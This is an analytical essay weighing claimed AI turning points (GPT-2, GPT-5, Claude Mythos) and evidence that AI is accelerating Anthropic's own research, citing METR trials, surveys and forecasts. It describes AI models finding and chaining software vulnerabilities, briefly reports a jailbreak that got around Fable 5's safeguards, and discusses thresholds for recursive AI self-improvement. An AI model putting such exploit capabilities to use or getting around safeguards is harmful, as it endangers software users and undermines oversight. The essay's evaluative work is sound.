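By November 2026 Willison counted three inflection points in twelve months. The first was the coding agents of November 2025. The second was Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, which he thought could solve almost any problem by brute force if it had a clear goal and the right tools. The third was a leap in 3D modelling and game design that autumn. The last two are too recent for anyone to know whether they will look as important in a year's time.

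Willison was less sure about a fourth. In the previous three weeks, with help from Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, he had published eight releases of his own software and worked through problems he had put off for years. It seemed to him that Fable could build any software a person could imagine and clearly describe. But he wrote that he was "still trying to decide" whether the model was a new inflection point or "just another incremental improvement".

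## Models their makers announced as turning points: GPT-2, GPT-5 and Claude Mythos

People were slow to see that ChatGPT, DeepSeek V3 and Opus 4.5 mattered. A collection limited to such cases would suggest that people in AI only ever underestimate models. It would also contain no false alarms, so nobody could calculate precision from it. The share sell-off of January 2025 was probably a false alarm, but it came from investors. Alarms from developers are harder to judge, because a developer knows more than anyone else about its unreleased model and also gains the most from public excitement.

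### GPT-2: nine months in stages

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model, trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text, could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI said it was withholding the full model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It released a much smaller version instead, as "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

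AI researchers usually share their models, and many specialists in language processing disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) listed their complaints the next day. They thought GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate media hype. The digital rights group EFF argued that hinting at dangers without backing them up carried its own risks, whether or not withholding the model was right. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media was easier to produce than ever, at a time when people relied more than ever on social media for the truth.

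OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes, and over the following months it released them from smallest to largest. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the time between releases allowed for study of each size's risks and benefits. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI would use what it learned from the smaller models to decide what to do with the larger ones. By August, OpenAI had released a version with 774 million parameters, about half the size of the full model. OpenAI (2019) planned to release the full model within a few months, but said that malicious use of the 774-million version could change the plan.

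OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November 2019, along with five findings listed in Synced (2019). People found GPT-2's writing convincing, for example, and other developers could train it further for harmful purposes. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It also acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

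This is a weak test of the original fear, because nobody outside OpenAI and its partners could misuse the full model while OpenAI was withholding it. It does show that a model half the size caused little visible harm in the months it was available, and OpenAI was reassured enough to release the full one. The announcement looks like a false alarm about GPT-2 itself. OpenAI's staff may still have been right about the technology in general, since they also wrote in November that misuse would become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent.

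Some people thought the precedent mattered more than the danger. MIT Technology Review quoted the view that future projects would now see staged release as an option. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded GPT-2's gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said the field would need many historical examples of handling high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them if there were none.

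Clark argued, in effect, that withholding GPT-2 was useful practice even if the model was not dangerous. That is a reasonable defence, and OpenAI had called the decision an experiment from the start. But most people took it as a warning of real danger. People who mistake practice for an emergency are slower to respond to the next warning, and critics of later warnings have often brought up GPT-2. Clark went on to co-found Anthropic, which gave one of those warnings in 2026.

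### GPT-5: on the trend, below the billing

Altman's statements before the launch of GPT-5 were mostly anecdotes, though the first was cautious. On 19 July 2025 he posted that GPT-5 was coming soon, but that OpenAI would not release a model capable of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad for many months. Four days later, on the comedian Theo Von's podcast, he described giving GPT-5 an emailed question that he did not quite understand. He said that it answered perfectly and that he felt useless by comparison. On 6 August, the day before the launch, he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station in *Star Wars*. At the launch he compared GPT-3 to a high-school student, GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to an expert with a PhD.

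OpenAI withheld nothing this time, and began giving GPT-5 to all ChatGPT users, including those who did not pay. GPT-5 was poorly received. In the launch video, one chart had a taller bar for 52.8% than for 69.1%. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was a set of models with a switch that chose between quick answers and slower reasoning. The switch broke on the first day, so many people got weaker answers than they should have. OpenAI had also removed GPT-4o, an older model whose manner many users liked, and had to bring it back for subscribers within days. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, called GPT-5 overdue, overhyped and underwhelming.

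Altman told reporters a week after the launch that OpenAI had badly mishandled parts of the rollout. This was a convenient explanation, since a company can fix a rollout more easily than a disappointing model. Independent measurements partly support it, though. METR's first estimate of GPT-5's time horizon was 138 minutes, compared with about 5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI had launched 877 days earlier:

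log₂(138 / 5) ≈ 4.8 doublings

877 days / 4.8 ≈ 183 days per doubling

GPT-5 was slightly behind the 165-day doubling time that METR first estimated for the period since 2023, but ahead of the seven-month doubling time it calculated for 2019 to early 2025. METR later revised its estimate of GPT-5's performance upward. An engineer who had extended METR's trend line from GPT-4 would have expected roughly the model that OpenAI released.

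Most users were comparing GPT-5 with models more recent than GPT-4. OpenAI had since released two reasoning models, o1 and o3, and METR had already estimated o3's time horizon at about an hour and a half in April. For anyone who had been paying for o3, GPT-5 was a modest improvement. It was also barely ahead of its rivals. OpenAI reported a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, two days after Anthropic reported 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1.

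GPT-5 therefore fell short of its announcement, but not far short of the trend. The disappointed critics may also have been a little hasty, since by October Willison partly credited GPT-5 with making coding agents effective.

### Claude Mythos Preview: what Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's warning in 2026 was more specific than OpenAI's in 2019. On 7 April, the company said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could outdo "all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". Over the previous few weeks, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

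It described three vulnerabilities that developers had already fixed. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. In Linux, the model had combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine.

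Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations. In the post, Anthropic predicted that such capabilities would soon spread to less careful developers and that the consequences "could be severe".

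Critics first objected that outsiders could not try the model. A sceptic quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* complained that Anthropic had not made clear under what conditions the model found the flaws, or how much people had helped, and suspected the company of "planting seeds in the hype garden". Marcus was less dismissive, and pointed out that an AI system does not need to be generally intelligent to cause harm. In June, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and flatly denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models.

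The UK government's AI Security Institute was able to test Claude Mythos Preview, and published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It found a step up over earlier models, most clearly in simulated attacks with many steps, though AI cyber capabilities were already improving rapidly. But, as the journalist Tom Quinn reported, the institute could not tell whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems.

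### Breaking in and finding the way in

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a careful review of the evidence, separates two skills that an attacker needs and that the announcement treated as one. The first is finding a vulnerability, which is a weakness in a program. The second is exploiting a known vulnerability, which means working out how to use it, for example to run the attacker's code on someone else's computer.

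For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and extended the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, reaching in April the level predicted for November, though the 90% interval is wide, from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5 months.

The review also explains why some informed people had thought the two models were equal. Several early tests used an unfinished version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5. Other tests were so easy that both models scored near the maximum. Harder tests and tests of the finished version showed a clear gap. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had meanwhile argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos did not break the trend, given its greater size and the time since earlier models, but that it had crossed a threshold where such skills became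 "quite scary". A model can cross a threshold while following a trend, much as the coding models of November 2025 may have done.

The evidence that Mythos was a leap in finding flaws is weaker. The number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. But Glasswing also brought a lot of money and attention to the search, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Nobody has published a comparison of Mythos and its predecessor on the same code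 for the same cost.

Epoch AI's main counterexample was curl, a program for transferring data that has had unusually thorough security checks. Mythos reported five flaws in it, but only one was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that Mythos found more than earlier tools had. Epoch AI inferred that the earlier tools had already caught nearly everything Mythos could find. That may be true, but curl still had flaws that Mythos missed. According to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*, a community effort soon found 18 more, all minor or moderate, including one that was 25 years old.

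Epoch AI thought Mythos's practical advantages in finding software flaws were probably fewer false reports and better judgement of which flaws were serious. Later data cast some doubt on the second advantage. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Mythos might still judge severity better than older models did, but it overstates how serious flaws are.

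### Seven months of counting

Since April, supporters and sceptics have argued over how many of the flaws have been fixed. Anthropic publishes running totals for open-source software, and Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, has been checking them.

| Anthropic's open-source findings | Early September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Marked "fixed" in the public ledger | 202 | 217 |
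| Patched by the software's maintainers, on Anthropic's dashboard | 421 | 629 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses the ledger, which shows 15 more fixes in two months, and calls that damning. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) uses the dashboard, which also includes patches by maintainers who never replied to Anthropic's report. By that count, there were 208 more fixes. VulnCheck was also suspicious of Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings were genuine. Cornelißen notes that this rate covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms had checked, about a sixth of the total, and that duplicates count as genuine by definition.

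Most of the gap between 629 and 37,966 consists of findings still waiting to be reported to maintainers. By November Anthropic had reported only 5,087, because people have to check them first, and some maintainers had asked it in May to slow down. These counts also exclude what partners such as Microsoft found and fixed in their own products, which may well be the larger part.

VulnCheck also tested what it calls the danger narrative. Attackers had used two of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, or 0.45%. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) puts the figure for all flaws found with AI tools in the first half of 2026 at 14 out of 1,061, or 1.3%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) notes that this is roughly the rate for vulnerabilities in general. But the warning was about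 what would happen when attackers had such a model, and these are flaws that defenders found and reported. If Glasswing worked as intended, attackers would rarely get to use them, so a low rate is as consistent with a successful defence as with an exaggerated threat.

Anthropic's forecast that the capability would spread quickly has been partly tested, and it was right. Lambert (2026) judged in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model anyone can download, had reached Mythos's level. A few weeks earlier, Lambert had written that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos itself in April. He was answering warnings like that of the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who had said on 10 April that Mythos in criminal hands "would be an actual disaster".

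A run of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, including the programming language PHP, followed in October, and some people called it Black October. At the end of the month, Lambert largely stood by his claim because the chaos had so far been limited to the companies that run large digital products. But he said he was nervous about it and that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word. Wiblin had also changed his view, and in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* he put himself at 50/50 on the question.

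Epoch AI (2026) has the best figures on the wider change. The same 21 organisations published around 2,500 serious vulnerabilities in July, about five times the highest monthly total before Mythos. Some of the rise came from more people looking, and some was unrelated to Mythos because OpenAI had begun a similar programme. Disclosures of serious vulnerabilities have clearly passed a turning point, and Anthropic announced it at about the right time. It is still unclear whether successful attacks will follow the same course.

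### Nine weeks from withheld to public

On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos. On 9 June it released such a model, Claude Fable 5, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. Fable 5 was the same model as the new Mythos 5, but with added safeguards. Mythos 5 itself went only to approved organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that a weaker model, Opus 4.8, would answer questions about cybersecurity or biology in place of Fable 5.

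On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable or Mythos, and the company shut both models down for all customers (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Mike Masnick (2026) of the news site Techdirt wrote that the trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting around the safeguards, which Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had reported to the government. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, and access began to return the next day.

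The quick release can support either side. Anthropic had said in April that it eventually wanted to offer such models widely once it had better safeguards, so it did roughly what it had said it would, though sooner than "eventually" suggests. A sceptic would say that a danger that could be solved in 18 days was never so grave, or that the work was not finished. The jailbreak makes the second objection more serious than the first.

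### What an announcement is worth

Anthropic measured the capability it was warning about before it announced Mythos, which OpenAI had not done with GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI had tested GPT-2's language skills by that February, but its findings on how convincing people found the text, and how easily others could adapt the model for harm, came over the next nine months. Altman's evidence for GPT-5 was his feeling about one email, until benchmark results followed at launch. Anthropic had found software flaws that the software's own developers could confirm. For many other flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document, which lets anyone check later that the document already existed and has not changed. A hash is good dated evidence for a claim that has to stay secret for a while. Anthropic's measurements did not compare Mythos with older models on an equal budget,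 and most of the later doubt about Mythos concerns that missing comparison.

A company's behaviour is evidence too. Announcing a historic model costs almost nothing, and makers of ordinary models do it all the time. Keeping a model off the market costs revenue, so a company with nothing special to hide has less reason to do it. Bayes' theorem shows how much this can matter. If *p* is the share of models that are momentous, *a* the chance that the maker of a momentous model sends a given signal, and *b* the chance that the maker of an ordinary one does, then:

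chance that the model is momentous, given the signal = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

With invented numbers, and one model in ten momentous:

| Signal | *a* | *b* | Chance that the model is momentous |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker calls it momentous | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| The maker calls it momentous and withholds it | 50% | 5% | 53% |

The announcement alone hardly changes the 10% estimate that a model is a turning point. Withholding the model raises the estimate to 53%, but only if few makers of ordinary models would do the same. If one in five would, perhaps because the publicity is worth more than the lost sales, the estimate rises only to 22%.

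Withholding GPT-2 lost OpenAI almost no sales, because it had no commercial products in early 2019. OpenAI lost some goodwill among researchers but got worldwide coverage, so critics had reason to suspect a stunt, even if they were wrong about the motive. OpenAI released GPT-5 at once, so there was no similar tradeoff.

Anthropic gave up more, because for nine weeks it did not sell its best model to the public while competing with OpenAI for the same customers. The $100 million overstates Anthropic's expense, because it is the list price of the computing and not what Anthropic pays for it. Participants who used up their credits could carry on at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.5, so the scheme was also a free trial for some of the world's largest companies. A model that expensive may have been hard to offer widely in April anyway.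 Fable 5, which cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, also benefited from its reputation as the public version of a model too dangerous to release. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* noted that the company was preparing for a possible stock market listing at the time.

Besides any lost sales, describing a product as something like a weapon invites the government to regulate it as one, and in June Anthropic had to withdraw its two newest models from every customer for more than two weeks. A marketing department is unlikely to have planned that. Anthropic probably believed its warning, though the warning was also good for business.

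A costly signal can show only that a company believes its own claim. OpenAI's staff were probably sincere about GPT-2 too, and they were wrong. Outsiders have to test whether the claim is true, which is harder when the company withholds the model. Schneier complained that with Glasswing, Anthropic "just says 'trust us'". Giving the AI Security Institute access to Mythos partly addressed this, but even outside tests misled people when run on the unfinished version, and some of the argument that spring was about a model that Anthropic's partners were not using.

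## Automated AI research: whether people inside the laboratories can tell that it has begun

People inside a laboratory struggle to tell how much its models speed up their own research, even though they can try every model it makes. Many scenarios of advanced AI depend on such a speedup, because AI that substantially speeds up AI research could produce better AI, which would speed up the research further. That would be a turning point in how fast AI capabilities grow.

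Automated AI research may already have begun. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much of the speedup AI had caused.

### The speed-up factor

The speed-up factor is a ratio:

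speed-up factor = progress per month with AI help / progress per month without it

If AI speeds up research by a factor of 2, a laboratory does in one month what would otherwise take two. Nobody observes how fast the laboratory would have moved without AI, because there is no identical laboratory working without it. People estimate that speed from the laboratory's past pace, employees' guesses, or small experiments in which some tasks have to be done without AI. But the past pace also depended on how many people and chips the laboratory had, employees can guess wrong, and an experiment on small tasks doesn't show how fast a whole laboratory moves.

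Faster coding also translates poorly into faster research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 40 of them spent on coding, and AI doubles the speed of coding while nothing else changes. The coding then takes 20 days and the rest still takes 60:

100 / (60 + 20) = 1.25

Even if coding took no time at all, the factor would be only 100/60, or about 1.67.

The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that "nothing else changes". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Faster coding can therefore change which research people do. The gain may be larger than calculated, or smaller if people had been right to skip the extra experiments.

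### The trial in which developers misjudged their own speed

The best evidence on whether people can sense their own speed-up comes from a randomised trial at METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading tools in the first half of 2025.

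Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After doing the work, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but they had actually taken 19% longer with AI.

That result is now old. In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. It published the results in February 2026 (METR 2026).

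| | Change in time with AI | 95% interval, where given | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected before the first trial | −24% | – | 1.32 |
| Believed after the first trial | −20% | – | 1.25 |
| Measured in the first trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Second experiment, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second experiment, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, and METR called the data an unreliable signal, mainly because the developers who expected the most from AI were staying away. Some refused to do half their work without it, and one developer compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they were holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and another developer completed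 none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, put the average at 6%, rising to 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and to 25% for the developer who gained most. None of these figures is close to a doubling, but the people and tasks most likely to show one had dropped out. This kind of experiment becomes less reliable as AI tools improve, because it depends on people being willing to work without them.

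We can therefore learn little about today's coding agents from the 2025 slowdown, but it still shows that a sincere report of being faster is weak evidence that someone is faster.

When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers in the spring, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, and the median reported gain in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's employees reported the smallest gain in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey covered different people and a different quantity from the trial, and its respondents were estimating from memory.

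### What laboratory staff report

Laboratories ask their employees the same kind of question and publish some of the answers in system cards, the documents that describe the tests they ran on a model. One Anthropic card, cited in *wunan's shortform*, gave a median self-reported speed-up of 2x among heavy users and a mean of over 3x, which implies that a few people gave very high answers. Commenters on the post were sceptical, partly because of METR's trial.

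Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report cited a survey to support its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) thought the survey had too few respondents, loaded framing and answer options that were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which can matter when a company surveys only a handful of colleagues. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model.

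The reported speed-ups then rose quickly. Anthropic published a figure of 4 for Claude Mythos Preview and said it was consistent with the company's experience of the model. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a Redwood Research post, objects that nobody had said what the 4 meant. Taken literally, it would mean that Anthropic's AI was as valuable to the company as having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour that passed. The post calls this very unlikely.

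Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that the company's engineers were each contributing eight times as much code per day as in earlier years, but added that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, found that if each line was as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled the speed of a researcher's total output in every economic model he tried. Some colleagues at METR disagreed. The assumption about code quality seems the most likely to be wrong, since an agent can write 200 lines where a careful programmer would write 50.

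By October, Anthropic's staff were saying in informal Slack emoji polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. Brinsa notes that METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

### Anthropic's answer about itself

Anthropic also has to judge the pace of its research against a threshold it set itself. Since July 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles dangerous capabilities, has defined "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the definition is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if the increase is plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing or other inputs.

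In a Risk Report published in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests were too easy to register further improvement. METR read the private version of the report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speedup of just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

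| 2026 | Who | Judgement at the time |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, in public | not yet a factor of 2 |
| August | Anthropic, in private | just below 2, plausibly above |
| Late September | Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 |
| Early November | Anthropic, filing for its share sale | "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | about 2 overall, mostly due to AI |
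| 6 November | Cotra | threshold apparently already crossed |

The September figure comes from Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

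Anthropic's staff evidently saw the change coming, but they could not tell whether it had crossed the threshold, because the gap between "just below 2" and "2" was far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. The company also had reasons to overstate the acceleration, which investors like to hear about, and to understate it, since crossing the threshold invites scrutiny. The share-sale filing is better evidence of what the company believed than a blog post would be, because investors can sue over it, but companies also use such filings to list even remote risks.

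### How METR arrived at "about twice"

METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October, reviewing Anthropic's records of computing, staffing and model performance, and interviewing about 15 employees. The main published evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR included unreleased models, dated by when most Anthropic employees got access to them. Anthropic's progress on this index was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.5 to 2.8).

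That interval covers only the uncertainty in the models' scores. Under other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it also drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, so some of its later speed may have been catching up. The team's overall judgement, which also drew on evidence it could not publish, was about 2, but the team would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

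A one-time jump can also look like a lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz concedes that, judging by public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single step up in an otherwise unchanged trend. The unreleased models make that argument harder to defend. On LessWrong, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos fits the data quite well, provided that progress afterwards is also 1.63 times as fast as before.

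It is harder still to tell how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thought other factors played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. One employee had named hiring as probably the biggest factor. The 80% is a subjective estimate, and readers cannot check the reasons for it because Anthropic removed them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

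Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that several measures of AI capability began improving faster around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. This shows that a new training method can speed up progress without AI doing the research. The 2024 speedup cannot explain what happened after October 2025, however, because it falls within METR's baseline period.

### Twelve times faster, twice the progress

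Employees who feel 12 times faster could be right even if their company is progressing only twice as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argues this in four steps.

1. Capability grows through more training compute and through better methods. If the two used to contribute equally and computing keeps its old pace, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total, since (1 + 3) / (1 + 1) = 2. If methods used to contribute two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra allows for anything from 2 to 3.
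2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. In a simple model where they matter equally, the pace of discovery is proportional to √(labour × computing).
3. With computing for experiments growing as before, making discoveries 2 to 3 times as fast requires the square of that in labour, or 4 to 9 times as much.
4. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so the boost has to keep growing to sustain the same pace. After several months, Cotra guesses, it would have to be about 10.

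This is close to the 12 in the Slack polls, but the match deserves little weight. Different assumptions in steps 1 and 2 would give a very different number, and the polls rely on staff's own estimates of their speed, a kind of evidence that METR's first trial discredited. If Anthropic's staff overestimated their speed by the same proportion as the developers did in 2025 (1.25 believed against 0.84 measured), the true figure would be about 8.

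In the earlier example, where coding was 40% of the work, even instant coding could not speed up the whole by more than 1.67 times. If AI alone has come close to doubling Anthropic's progress, it must be doing much more than speeding up coding, either by helping with other parts of research or by changing which experiments people run. Anyone who thinks that AI has sped up coding and little else should expect METR's estimate to come down.

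### The AI Futures Project's 1.7

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, turned METR's two judgements into a speed-up factor. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took the doubled pace and the 80% share and concluded that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by 1.7. The result fits a calculation in which causes multiply, so that AI contributes 80% of one doubling:

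2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

The estimate's accuracy depends on its inputs. METR would not have been surprised by a value anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and the same formula gives 1.2 for the low end and 2.4 for the high end. It gives 1.3 for the value of 1.4 that includes other developers' models.

The forecasters had not expected a speedup of 1.7. On 16 August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Even the most aggressive of those forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who studies AI timelines, had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz, who claimed not to be surprised by METR's result. The August forecast was published before that result, whereas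 Mowshowitz said he was unsurprised only after it. If METR is right, careful outside forecasters underestimated the speedup less than three months beforehand. If the true figure is near the bottom of METR's range, Greenblatt was about right.

After METR's report, all the update's authors expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather lose its human researchers than the AI, even if those humans were the best in the world. They based the forecast on several methods. Extending the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027, and extending staff reports of their own speed-up gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that reach a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, gives a median of February 2027, or somewhat later if the runs must also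 match a factor of 1.2 in May.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of them start from Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of it. Lifland and colleagues called part of the analysis highly preliminary and said they had published quickly because the subject was urgent.

### Tests with clear answers, and everything else

METR's tests of public models show the same fast improvement and its main limitation. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's time-horizon chart in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones and some that were more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), time horizons doubled every four months on the original chart,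 and some capabilities were still improving exponentially in the update.

Models did worse on open-ended work. METR, which designs AI evaluations, asked models to design new ones, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that this did not surprise the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor. The kind of training that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero depends on checkable answers, but it can take months to find out whether a research direction was good.

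Time horizons have been hard to forecast even for people who work with them. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess was that they would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the January forecast much too conservative. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the best models could by then do nearly all of its existing tasks.

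OpenAI's accounts of its own research are harder to reconcile. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Ten weeks later it published more measurements in a sequel, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models. Both accounts can be true, because a system that can do some three-day tasks may still fail half of the three-hour ones. But a manager who heard only the first account would expect the system to be far more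 reliable.

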